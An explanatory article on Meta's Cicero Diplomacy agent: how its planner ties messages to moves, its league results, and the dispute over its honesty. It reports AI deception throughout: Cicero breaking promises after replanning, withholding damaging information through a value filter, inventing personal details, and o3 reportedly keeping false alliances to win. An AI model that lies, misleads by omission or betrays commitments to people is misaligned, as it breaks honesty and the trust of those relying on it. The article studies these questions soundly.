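# Meta's Cicero: a Diplomacy-playing AI that ties its messages to its plans, and the dispute over its honesty

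## The game of Diplomacy and the claim that an honest agent can win it

Cicero is an artificial intelligence (AI) agent that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move their armies at once. Researchers at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, built it, and Meta (2022) announced it on 22 November 2022 as the first AI to play the game at a human level. Earlier programs had mostly played a version without negotiation or exchanged proposals in fixed codes. Cicero wrote free English to human opponents, and Meta did not tell them during the games that one of the players was a machine. It combined a language model with a planning program so that its messages followed from its planned moves. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science*, that Cicero finished in the top tenth of an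 online league while they kept its dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

The claim that Cicero won at Diplomacy honestly is surprising, because the game is notorious for betrayal. Peter Park and co-authors disputed it in 2023, accusing Cicero of premeditated deception on the basis of its game records. Who is right depends partly on what the game rewards and partly on what "honest" means.

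### How the game works

Allan Calhamer created Diplomacy in 1954, and it went on sale in 1959. The board is a map of Europe with 75 regions, and each player runs one of seven powers: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Thirty-four of the regions are supply centers, and each center a player controls can maintain one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centers and the other powers with three. A player who reaches 18 wins outright. The game uses no dice or cards, and every unit has the same strength.

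Play starts in 1901. Each year has a spring turn, a fall turn and a winter turn in which players add or remove units to match the number of centers they hold. In spring and fall, players first talk privately in pairs about planned moves, alliances, truces or whether to trust a third player, and nothing they say binds them. Each player then writes one order for each of their units, and all the orders take effect together. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighboring region or support another unit; a fleet can also carry an army across water.

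Most of the negotiation is about support. When one unit attacks another and neither has support, there is a standoff and neither moves. An attacker needs more support than the defender has, and a power with three or four units on several borders can seldom supply it alone. A unit can also support another player's units.

Suppose Austria has an army in Vienna, Italy has one in Tyrolia, and Germany has one in Bohemia, which borders both. If Austria attacks Bohemia alone, the attack is one against one and fails. If Italy orders its army to support the attack, it is two against one, and the German army must retreat or disband. (Germany could still hold Bohemia by supporting it from Munich.) Austria therefore asks Italy for support, and Italy agrees.

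Italy may meanwhile have struck a different bargain with Germany, under which the army in Tyrolia attacks Vienna with support from the German army in Bohemia. Austria's army attacks Bohemia without help and fails, while Italy's attack on Vienna succeeds, two against one. (Attacking a unit normally cancels the support it is giving, but not when that support is for an attack on the region the attacker came from.) If this happens in the fall, Italy also takes Vienna's supply center. Players call this a backstab, or a stab. Everyone sees the orders, so Austria learns at once that Italy broke its word, but not when Italy decided to break it.

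Outright wins are uncommon. Most games end in an agreed draw or at a date fixed beforehand, which in Cicero's games was the end of 1908, and the players then need some way to divide the result. Cicero's league used sum-of-squares scoring. If Cᵢ is the number of centers that player i holds at the end, then

score of player i = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

The seven scores add up to 100%, so the average is always 1/7, or about 14.3%. Squaring the center counts favors players with many centers. If the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers, the leader holds 29% of the centers but scores 42%, and the runner-up scores 27%. If the leader takes one center from the runner-up on the last turn, the leader's score rises to almost 50%, and no one can retaliate because the game is over. Under the other common system, draw-size scoring, the survivors split the result equally, so the same capture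 would earn nothing. A player in Cicero's league therefore had a reason to betray a neighbor late in the game.

Players also have reasons to keep their word. Others discover a betrayal as soon as the orders are revealed, the victim may spend the rest of the game on revenge, and a player whom nobody trusts must attack without other players' support. Whether these risks outweigh the gains from betrayal is an empirical question, which makes the claim about Cicero worth testing.

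### Why researchers took it up

Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, describe a game in which players gain resources "through a mix of teamwork and betrayal". Any two players can gain at the expense of a third, so players have reason to cooperate even though the seven players' scores add up to a fixed total. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, place games on a scale from pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the others, to pure conflict, where one player's gain is always another's loss. Mixed-motive games, in which interests sometimes align and sometimes clash, lie in between. They point out that pure conflict is almost entirely confined to two-player games, because a third player usually gives some pair a reason to team up.

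Where a game falls on this scale determines how useful talk is. In chess, a message from the opponent is useless, because a player does better to ignore anything the opponent wants them to hear. Players with fully shared interests have no reason to deceive each other. When players have mixed motives, talk is useful but dishonesty is tempting. Dafoe and colleagues also describe the commitment problem, in which two players can understand each other perfectly and still fail to cooperate because neither can bind itself to do its part. Outside games, the usual remedies are contracts and reputation. Diplomacy has no enforceable contracts, and Cicero's league hid usernames during play, so players could not easily carry a reputation from one game to the next.

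Dafoe and five co-authors made the argument to a wider audience in *Nature* in 2021. They wrote that real relationships "almost always involve a mixture of common and conflicting interests", a passage that Bakhtin and colleagues quote in the supplement to the *Science* paper. Dafoe and his co-authors offered Diplomacy as an example of a setting for studying cooperation. They also thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021).

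Diplomacy supplied some evidence for that last point, because self-play, the method used to master chess and Go, did not carry over. In self-play, a program learns by playing very many games against copies of itself, without human examples. This can work in two-player games of pure conflict because the right kind of learning converges on a strategy that, in a balanced game, does not lose on average whatever the opponent does. The program therefore doesn't need to know anything about its opponent's habits, but in a game with alliances it does need to know how its allies tend to behave.

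In Diplomacy without messages, which players call no-press or gunboat, Austria and Italy can drive the Germans out of Bohemia in two ways. The army in Vienna can attack with support from the army in Tyrolia, or Tyrolia can attack with support from Vienna. If both attack, or both support, the Germans stay. Partners who share a convention about who leads will succeed every time. Self-play will produce some such convention, but nothing in the process steers it towards the one that people use. Language is the extreme case, since nothing would steer programs that invented a code among themselves towards English.

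Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. Their agent DORA learned dialogue-free Diplomacy from self-play alone. In a two-player version, it averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for chance. In the seven-player game, one DORA scored 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on records of human games. That was somewhat below the 14.3% expected from equal play. One SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. They then trained DORA again, still without human data, from a different random start. One copy of either version scored between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other. Each version played well with copies of itself but poorly among players that had settled on different conventions.

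Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, then ran a tournament of 200 games without dialogue, each with one agent and six humans. DORA had an average score of 13% over its 50 games, while two versions of a newer agent, Diplodocus, averaged 26% and 27%. Diplodocus also learned through self-play, but its training penalized it for straying from the way humans play. With standard errors of three to four points, DORA may well have been an average player in the tournament, but luck is a less likely explanation for its gap to Diplodocus. Starting from human play before self-play was not enough without this penalty. An agent trained that way drifted from human habits and scored 15% in a mixed pool of programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

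The number of players does not explain the failure, since self-play without human data had already beaten strong professionals at six-player poker. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest it may have worked there because poker offers few chances to cooperate. Meta concluded that in a game with allies, an agent has to model what people will actually do, rather than what they would do if they were copies of the agent. Cicero's planner therefore has the same kind of penalty as Diplodocus's, and its language model learned from human games.

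An agent that plays like a human won't necessarily be honest, since human players lie. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) sought honesty through punishment, using agents that agree on formal contracts about the next turn instead of chatting in English. Agents that broke contracts whenever it looked profitable won two to three times as often as agents that always kept them, until the others began to answer each breach by working against the offender for the rest of the game. An agent tuned to exploit these punishers ended up keeping 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts. It still won slightly more often than they did, by saving its rare breaches for late in the game, when its victims were less able to retaliate. FAIR tried to make Cicero honest through the way it composes its messages, rather than relying on the other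 players to keep it honest.

### Lies, broken promises and misleading truths

"Honest" can mean several things here, and the war over Bohemia illustrates the differences. If Italy tells Austria "I'm supporting you into Bohemia" after agreeing with Germany to take Vienna, Italy is lying, because it believes the statement is false and says it to get Austria to act on it.

Now suppose Italy means what it says. It enters the order to support Austria, then hears from Germany that Austria is about to march on Venice, and changes the order before the deadline. Austria may lose just as much as before, but Italy's message matched its plan when Italy sent it. Italy broke a sincere promise, and one can blame it for that, particularly if it never warned Austria, without calling the original message a lie.

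Italy can also deliberately mislead Austria without lying or making a promise. It says, truthfully, that the German army in Bohemia threatens Vienna and that Italy does not plan to take Bohemia. Austria concludes that its Italian border is safe, sends its army against the Germans, and loses Vienna to the Italian army in Tyrolia.

Each of these calls for different evidence. Anyone who has the messages and the orders can count broken commitments, meaning moves that a player promised in a message and then didn't play. That count includes both Italy's lie and its change of mind. Telling them apart requires knowing what the speaker was planning when the message was sent, which nobody can look up for a human player. Cicero is easier to check because it computes a set of planned moves before it writes, and a record of those plans can be compared with the text. Neither check detects misleading truths.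 Finding one requires judging what the listener was likely to infer and whether the speaker was counting on it.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran into part of this problem when they prepared human games as training material. They wanted to label each message with the moves it was about, but they could not simply use the orders the players later submitted, because a message might have been dishonest or later messages might have changed the sender's plans. They handled these two cases separately, but neither case includes a player who misleads others by telling the truth.

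Meta's researchers tie Cicero's honesty to one design decision: it writes its messages from the move it intends to play in the current turn. They acknowledge that it occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans, and they count these among its mistakes. A garbled message that nobody designed to mislead is an error rather than a lie. Their description of Cicero as "largely honest" is best read as meaning that its messages usually matched its plan when it sent them. An agent could meet that standard and still change its plan a minute later without telling the ally who was relying on it.

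## What the design shows: how planned moves become messages

Cicero's planning program gives the language model an intent, which is a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. The language model writes messages based on the intent, and filters reject some of them. Cicero's honesty depends on how closely its messages follow the intent and how long it sticks to the intent after sending them.

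### Predicting what other players will do

Suppose again that there is a war over Bohemia, and Cicero is playing Austria. Italy has promised that its army in Tyrolia will support the Austrian attack, but that army could attack Vienna instead. Before Cicero writes anything, it has to estimate which move Italy will make.

Cicero starts from the anchor policy, a prediction of how a human in Italy's place would move. This comes from a model that Meta trained on human games to predict players' orders from the board, the recent moves and the conversation. On its own, such a model's predictions are easily skewed by false messages. In one position, Bakhtin and colleagues found that the model gave a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway. They then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but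 the model now gave Belgium a probability of 85%. They suspect that the model had learned to treat such thanks as a sign of a real agreement, because players in human games mostly send them after one.

The planning algorithm, piKL, corrects the prediction by taking the player's interests into account. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also plays roughly as humans do. If π is the player's policy, τ is the anchor policy and u(π) is the expected score against the other players' predicted moves, the player maximizes

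U(π) = u(π) − λ·KL(π‖τ)

KL(π‖τ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of π(a)·log(π(a)/τ(a)) over all moves a. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π puts more weight on moves that are improbable under τ. The anchor strength λ sets how much that costs. If Q(a) is the estimated value of move a, the best policy is

π(a) ∝ τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

where ∝ means that the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

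Suppose the anchor policy gives the promised support a probability of 0.8 and the attack on Vienna 0.2. Suppose also that Italy's expected final score is 0.10 if it keeps the promise and 0.14 if it attacks, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1. The anchor policy's odds of keeping the promise are 4 to 1, and the formula multiplies them by exp((0.10 − 0.14)/λ). At λ = 0.1 the multiplier is 0.67, and Italy keeps its promise with a probability of about 73%. At λ = 0.01 the multiplier is 0.018, and the probability drops to about 7%.

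In a real game the values are not fixed, because what Italy gains by attacking depends on what Austria does. So piKL updates both players' policies repeatedly, 256 times for each pair in Cicero's case. Cicero also draws λ afresh in each round from six values, which run from 0.001 to 0.3 before some adjustments for the position. Bakhtin and colleagues had developed this method for Diplodocus. In effect, the method allows for Italy being either a player who does the expected thing or one who chases points. With the numbers above, averaging over the six values gives Italy about a 35% chance of keeping its word.

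Considering players' interests can improve predictions of human play as well as make an agent stronger. Jacob and colleagues first tested this in chess, using a search method with a similar built-in penalty. A model that imitates players rated around 1900 correctly predicted 53.2% of their moves on its own and 54.3% with search. In dialogue-free Diplomacy, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better.

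Cicero runs the calculation separately for each of its six opponents, using only its conversation with that opponent. Its prediction for Germany therefore doesn't assume that Germany knows what Austria and Italy have agreed in private.

### From a plan to a message

Next, Cicero chooses its own move. Put it in Italy's seat this time, so that it is the one that has promised support. It picks the move a with the highest value of

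u(a) + λ·log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human in Cicero's position would make move a after the same conversations. The term favors moves that fit what Cicero has said. With the same numbers as before, the promised support comes to about 0.099 and the attack to about 0.135, so Cicero attacks Vienna.

The chosen move is Cicero's half of the intent. The planner passes on only one move for Cicero, which Bakhtin and colleagues say avoids "inconsistency between dialogue and behavior". For the recipient's half, Cicero considers moves that the recipient might plausibly make and that human players might plausibly discuss at that point. A move counts as plausible if it is at least a tenth as probable as the most probable one. Cicero then picks the move that gives Cicero itself the highest expected score, though that move may well help the recipient too. If Cicero means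 to support Austria into Bohemia, for example, the intent might pair that support with an Austrian attack there, and the message would propose the attack.

A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes the message. Meta took a model already trained on internet text and trained it further on messages from 40,408 games on the website webDiplomacy.net. The model receives the intent, the board, the earlier orders and Cicero's conversations with all the other players. The message changes with the intent. In one position, Cicero, playing England, planned to land an army in Belgium, and the model wrote to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" (from Edinburgh to Belgium). When the researchers gave it a plan to help France into Belgium instead, it wrote a message offering France support.

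Cicero generates several candidate messages and filters them. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense such as wrong place names or miscounted armies, and in the league games they rejected 53% of the candidates. Another filter checks that the message fits Cicero's planned move, and a third estimates whether sending it would hurt Cicero's prospects. Simpler rules block insults, repetition and some off-topic remarks.

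### How Meta labelled the human messages

Training the language model to base its messages on intents required human messages paired with intents. The players' final orders did not reliably show what those intents were. Bakhtin and colleagues defined the intent of a message as the moves that sender and recipient would most probably make if neither wrote anything more. They trained a separate model to predict those moves from the conversation up to that point. To make its predictions follow the text closely, they added two invented messages at the end, in which each player tells the other, "I've entered those orders."

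Suppose a human playing Italy wrote "I'm supporting you into Bohemia" and then attacked Vienna. The label for this message should be the support, since that is the move the message describes. The language model then learns that people who plan to give support write messages like this one. Italy's lie thus serves as an example of an honest message, and Meta did not have to remove it from the training data.

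Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) write in *AI Deception* that Meta trained Cicero "on a 'truthful' subset of the dataset". This is an easy misreading. Meta used the subset to train the model that assigned the labels, while the model that writes Cicero's messages learned from all 12.9 million human messages except 20,563 kept back for validation. To make the subset, Meta's researchers gave each turn a "lie score" based on how likely it was that someone would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and they removed only the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The score misses lies that nobody noticed, and it doesn't distinguish a lie from a sincere promise that the player later broke.

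Removing those turns helped a little. The researchers labelled 194 messages by hand and checked how often the predicted moves included the right orders. The basic labelling model was right 77% of the time. This rose to 87% when they started from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations, 93% with the invented agreements, and 97% with the truthful subset.

### How closely messages matched plans

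Two expert players rated unfiltered messages for 126 game situations. They judged 92.86% of messages consistent with Cicero's plan when the language model received intents (9 were inconsistent), and 83.33% when it received the board but no intents (21 were inconsistent). The model without intents did fairly well because a message can be consistent with a plan without revealing it, especially if the message is vague. The experts did not know which model had written each message, but they had co-written the paper and had picked the situations for being interesting. The ratings are therefore better evidence that intents helped than of how often Cicero contradicted itself in ordinary play.

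A sample from actual games suggests that outright contradictions were rarer. Among 1,013 messages from five games that an early version played against humans, annotators found 20 that did not match the intent. Meta used these messages to tune the filter that checks for such mismatches. The filter estimates how probable Cicero's planned move is given the conversation, first without the candidate message and then with it, and rejects the message if the probability drops by more than 0.005. At that setting, it caught 13 of the 20 mismatches but also rejected 24% of the other messages.

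Seven mismatches would then remain among about 760 messages. Cicero sent around 130 messages per game in the league, so at the same rate roughly one message per game would have contradicted its plan. This estimate is rough because it relies on an early version and the same messages that Meta used to tune the filter. Still, it supports Meta's claim that Cicero's messages usually matched its plan when it sent them.

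### Where honesty can fail

The biggest gap between Cicero's messages and its moves arises after it sends a message, because it recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives one and plays the latest plan at the end of the turn. This replanning makes it responsive. In one example from the paper, Cicero, playing France, proposes a truce to England. If England accepts, Cicero expects England to withdraw and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero expects an attack and sends the fleet against Edinburgh.

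But a message from one player can also change a plan that Cicero has already described to another. Suppose Cicero, as Italy, has promised Austria support, and Germany then offers a better deal. Bakhtin and colleagues describe no step that compares the new plan with earlier promises or sends Austria a correction. Cicero's developers, answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official in December 2022, acknowledged that Cicero "may change its mind about what moves to make" but denied that it lied intentionally. A LessWrong post, *Meta AI announces Cicero*, points to a case in Meta's video in which Austria tells Russia that it will keep Galicia free of troops and then moves an army in.

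Time pressure made this worse. League games allowed only five minutes for negotiation, so Meta used a separate machine for the conversation with each player. A message took 10 to 30 seconds to generate, and only a new message from the same player would interrupt it. If Germany changed Cicero's plans while Cicero was writing to Austria, the message to Austria could still reflect the old plan. So even the narrow guarantee that a message matches the plan at the moment of sending was only approximate.

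The paper doesn't state how large a gain must be before Cicero drops a promised move, but its formula for choosing a move implies a threshold. If the promised move is four times as probable as the alternative under the anchor policy, Cicero drops it for any gain in expected score above λ × log 4, which is about 0.004 when λ is 0.003. That is 0.4 percentage points, in a game where the average score is 14.3%. Even if the promised move is 99 times as probable, a gain of 0.014 is enough. Bakhtin and colleagues write that Cicero's choice of move is "as consistent as possible with its dialogue", but with λ this low, consistency mainly affects the choice between moves with nearly equal expected scores. Most of the λ values that Cicero uses to predict other players are higher, so it generally predicts that they will stick to what they said more than it does.

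A player might still keep a promise because breaking it would make an enemy, but Cicero largely leaves this out of its calculation. It estimates future scores with a model that Meta trained through self-play without messages. The model receives the board and recent orders, so it can learn that an attack tends to bring retaliation, but it can't detect whether the attack also broke a promise. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect its relationships over the course of a game.

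The post *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that the consistency between messages and plans was so short-lived that it "hardly deserved the name". This is a fair objection to calling Cicero a reliable ally. The post also proposes that Cicero gamed its instructions, which is harder to reconcile with its design. Cicero sent no messages during self-play, so it could not have learned there that false promises are useful, and its language model only imitated people.

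Cicero's promises about later turns are even less connected to its plans. The planner chooses moves for the current turn only. To save time, Meta filled in the rest of the intent, up to the next turn in which units move, with a model that imitates what human players tend to talk about. Meta AI presents one conversation from 1901 as a success. In it, Italy agrees to attack Turkey but asks for Austria's help in 1902, and Cicero, playing Austria, replies, "Of course, happy to do that!" Cicero might well have helped in 1902, but its planner had not chosen any moves for that year, so its answer reflected what people say in that situation rather than a decision to help.

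Cicero can also mislead by leaving things out. Its value filter estimates how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidate messages, and how well Cicero's planned move would then do. If the candidates differ enough, it discards the worst three and picks one of the others at random. Meta introduced the filter because a model that writes from its true plan may give the plan away. If Cicero is playing Italy and is about to take Vienna, a message that reveals the attack would score badly because Austria would defend. A truthful remark about the German threat from Bohemia would score well because it might draw the Austrian army away. A false promise of support would also score well, and only the imperfect check against Cicero's plan would stop it.

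Meta's rules for when Cicero should write had a similar effect. In the first two game years, Cicero tried to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, one rule prompted it to write to any player it planned to support or join in attacking a common opponent. There was no such rule for players it planned to attack.

Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, admitted in Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* that the bot would sometimes "strategically leave out information". Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on the team, gave a milder account in Vice's *Meta’s Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*. He said that Cicero had learned by itself not to volunteer information but would usually answer a direct question honestly. If he is right, opponents could protect themselves by asking. But saying that Cicero learned this by itself understates Meta's part, since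 Meta built the value filter to hold back damaging information.

Finally, an intent contains only moves by Cicero and the player it is writing to. When Cicero gives its reasons, reports what a third player is planning or talks about itself, no plan determines whether the statement is true. Meta considered richer intents, including other players' moves, but they would have been harder to label and harder for the planner to choose. Small talk is the clearest case. The language model learned from people who complain about their internet connections and mention earlier games, and when it imitates them it makes things up. Meta's main defense was a list of about 100 blocked words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", but Cicero still told an opponent that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

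## What measured games show: strength, cooperation and broken promises

Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. The league played "blitz" Diplomacy, with five minutes of negotiation per turn and games that ended within two hours. Cicero faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it scored 25.8% on average, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. (The second figure follows from the first, because the seven scores in a game add up to 100%.)

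### What "human-level" means

Cicero's rank among individual players is more informative. It came tenth of 83, but six of the nine players above it had played only one game, in which a good start and some luck can produce a score of 49%. Cicero came fourth among the 46 participants who played more than one game, which is the basis for the claim that it ranked in the top 10%. It came second among the 19 who played at least five games, behind a player who averaged 35.1% over 11 games.

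Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The 21 participants could play up to six games each, and the organizers ranked them by the average of their best three. That rule favors participants who play more games, and only six played five or more.

Cicero was "human-level" in the sense that it was one of the stronger players in this league. The results don't show that it could beat the best players in the world or do as well in slower games. It probably benefited from meeting 37 of its 82 opponents only once, and from the short turns, since a human has to handle six conversations alone while Cicero had a separate machine for each. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure also kept players from noticing its mistakes, and they expect formats with longer and more detailed negotiation to be harder.

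Cicero also earned its scores against people who thought it was human. WebDiplomacy tells its users that the site takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents, but Meta did not tell Cicero's opponents that they were playing against one. Bakhtin and colleagues say they withheld this because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human and because they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier experiments with dialogue-free Diplomacy, some players had tried to work out which opponent was the machine so they could attack it.

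No message during the league games showed that anyone suspected an AI. In a chat after one game, a player wondered whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but the suspicion did not spread. After the experiments, Meta informed all the participants, offered them a way to contact the researchers, and asked for their consent before publishing their conversations.

### Whether talking helped Cicero cooperate

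A high score could come from good tactics alone. To find out whether conversation also helped Cicero work with other players, Bakhtin and colleagues looked at orders in which one player supported another player's unit. They compared the orders Cicero gave with those it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had written a message. They also computed what Diplodocus, their agent for dialogue-free Diplomacy, would have ordered in the same positions. The numbers are averages per game.

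| Orders | Supports given to other players | Supports, given or received, for a move that was played | Supports, given or received, that changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero, after talking | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Cicero, before talking | 5.8 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Diplodocus | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Diplodocus would have ordered the most supports, but many would have backed moves that nobody made. Talking made Cicero's supports more useful, though humans still coordinated better with one another. Part of Cicero's improvement may come from hearing what others planned to do, which takes no skill at persuasion.

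Bakhtin and colleagues also ran matches between programs, with 280 games per pairing, to see which parts of Cicero mattered. In most of them, one agent played against six "imitation agents", which copy the moves and messages of skilled humans without planning. Cicero scored 32.0%, compared with 35.8% without its nonsense filters and 35.5% without intents or any filters. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the parts meant to make Cicero's messages sensible and truthful did not raise its score and may have lowered it slightly.

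The researchers distrust this test because the score against imitation agents depended almost entirely on how many messages an agent sent. Cicero scored 13.7% when silent and 50.4% when allowed to send about four times as many messages as usual. With that higher limit but no intents, it scored 52.0%. Allies in human games write to each other often, so the imitation agents had learned to treat anyone who sent many friendly messages as a friend. Removing the filters let more messages through, and their content hardly mattered.

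Talk was much less effective against six copies of Cicero. The talkative version scored 15.7% against them and the version without intents scored 14.5%, both close to the 14.3% expected if all players were equally strong. Only games against people, played with and without intents, could show whether tying messages to plans raised or lowered Cicero's score. The matches are better evidence for the value of planning, since a single imitation agent scored 4.5% against six Ciceros.

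### Games against people who knew about the bot

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, independently tested Cicero with the code Meta had released. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and told them beforehand that a bot would be playing. Each of the 24 games had two to four humans, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Negotiations lasted ten minutes per turn, and games usually ended after 14 turns.

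Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. On average, a copy of Cicero won about one game in five, and a human at most one in 17. For each of the seven powers, Cicero also finished with more supply centers on average than humans did. The gap was widest for Austria, where Cicero averaged 7.9 centers and humans 1.0, and narrowest for Italy, where the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

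Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people who know about the bot can reliably identify it. The F-score for players' guesses, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed bots and false alarms, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. But most of each human's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score measures how well players identified those copies, someone who called every opponent a bot would also have scored about 0.8. The result therefore does not show that people could identify a single Cicero among six humans.

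### Counting broken commitments

To count broken commitments, the researchers trained a program to translate messages into a formal notation, extract any move the sender had committed to, and look for it in the sender's final orders. They also asked the human players to enter their planned moves before each negotiation, and logged Cicero's planned moves too. They counted a suggestion as successful persuasion if a player then adopted the suggested move and it was not in their original plan.

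| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Success rate of persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | 10.9% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

Per message, Cicero broke its word to humans half as often as humans broke theirs to each other. But each copy of Cicero also sent about twice as many messages, roughly 205 per game compared with 107 for a human. Per game, then, the two broke nearly the same number of commitments, about 1.3 for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each human. The study does not report the most useful figure, the share of promises that each side broke. All the percentages are low partly because many messages promise nothing. About half of the 8,878 messages that annotators labeled to train the program contained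 no move.

The detector was also error-prone. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The detector flagged 39 messages, 20 of them correctly, so about half of its alarms were false and it missed more than a quarter of the real cases (precision 0.51, recall 0.71). In one false alarm, Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if its unit was driven out of Serbia, and the detector classified this as a promise to move to Serbia. The comparison between Cicero and humans could still hold if such errors affected both equally, but the two write differently, so that isn't guaranteed.

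The program missed some kinds of deception because it looked only for specific moves. In one game, a human playing Italy told Cicero, which was playing Turkey, that it was open to an alliance. The researchers judged this deceptive, but the program could not detect it because Italy had not named a move. False offers of friendship are among the most useful lies in Diplomacy, and many could go uncounted for the same reason. The program also looked back only one message, so it missed agreements that players reached over a longer conversation.

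The count also includes sincere promises that players later broke. A human playing England wrote that they were holding London, marked the message as truthful, and then moved the army to Edinburgh. Wongkamjan and colleagues used Cicero's logged plans to measure persuasion, but they judged its commitments only against its final orders. Their figures show how often Cicero broke its commitments, but not whether its messages matched its plans when it sent them.

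### Distrust and persuasion

Humans suspected Cicero of lying far more often than its broken commitments would suggest. They marked as lies 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero and 7.1% of those from other humans. The suspicions that could be checked were usually wrong. Humans marked 162 messages from other humans as lies, but the senders had labelled only five of those as lies. In 45% of responses to a survey after the games, respondents agreed that human players had communicated transparently, and in 17% they agreed that the AI players had.

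The study does not settle why people distrusted Cicero. Cicero's contradictions and unannounced changes of plan may have looked like lying. Players also knew that bots were present, which may have made them more suspicious of them.

Humans were readier to lie to Cicero than to each other. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to other humans. Wongkamjan and colleagues report this as 3.7% against 0.6%, but they divide both numbers by all the messages that humans sent. Dividing each number by the messages humans sent to that group gives about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for humans. USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), an account from one of the universities involved, says that humans lied more to Cicero once they had recognized it as an AI. Meta had feared roughly this when it decided not to tell the league's players that Cicero was an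 AI.

This distrust makes the persuasion results harder to interpret. Both humans and Cicero tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but humans succeeded with other humans about twice as often as Cicero did. Cicero may have argued badly, or people may have ignored good suggestions because they came from a bot. The definition of persuasion may also lower Cicero's success rate, because Cicero proposes moves that it already rates as plausible for the recipient, and a proposal does not count as a success if the recipient was already planning the move.

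### How much the messages contributed to winning

Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of language in 180 games, each among seven copies of Cicero. Four copies played without messages and three could communicate. In 60 games those three wrote ordinary English, in another 60 only their messages about game actions got through, and in the last 60 the researchers replaced their messages with random ones from old games. Messages about game actions gave the best results, adding 0.2 supply centers compared with random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

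USC Viterbi takes this to suggest that negotiation plays little part in Cicero's success, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion because Cicero is hard to persuade. Its planner gives less weight to what other players say when their interests suggest they will act differently, and humans had much less success persuading Cicero than persuading each other. Messages seem to have some value even among copies of Cicero. In Meta's simulations, a copy that neither sent nor read messages scored a below-average 10.5% against six ordinary copies.

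A better test would restrict Cicero's messages in games against people, and Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten such games. The result would also matter for Park and co-authors' claim that deception helped Cicero win, because if Cicero's messages added little to its score, the deceptive ones cannot have added much.

### Whether the language models that lie also win

By 2025, general-purpose language models could play full games of Diplomacy from written instructions, without a planner like Cicero's or special training on human games. That June, the technology publisher Every launched a project in which such models play against each other. In *AI Diplomacy*, Every lists 18 of them and says that the most successful "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players".

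According to the makers' launch note on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page, OpenAI's o3 was "lying and backstabbing its way to victory", while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play* reports that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns. These accounts describe memorable games and do not show that lying caused o3 to win.

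In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the project's technical paper, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. Larger models generally did better, and o3 and the Chinese model Kimi-K2 did best. The researchers also tracked promises by four models over eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o picked out a promise from the model's messages, and another judged whether the model's next orders kept it.

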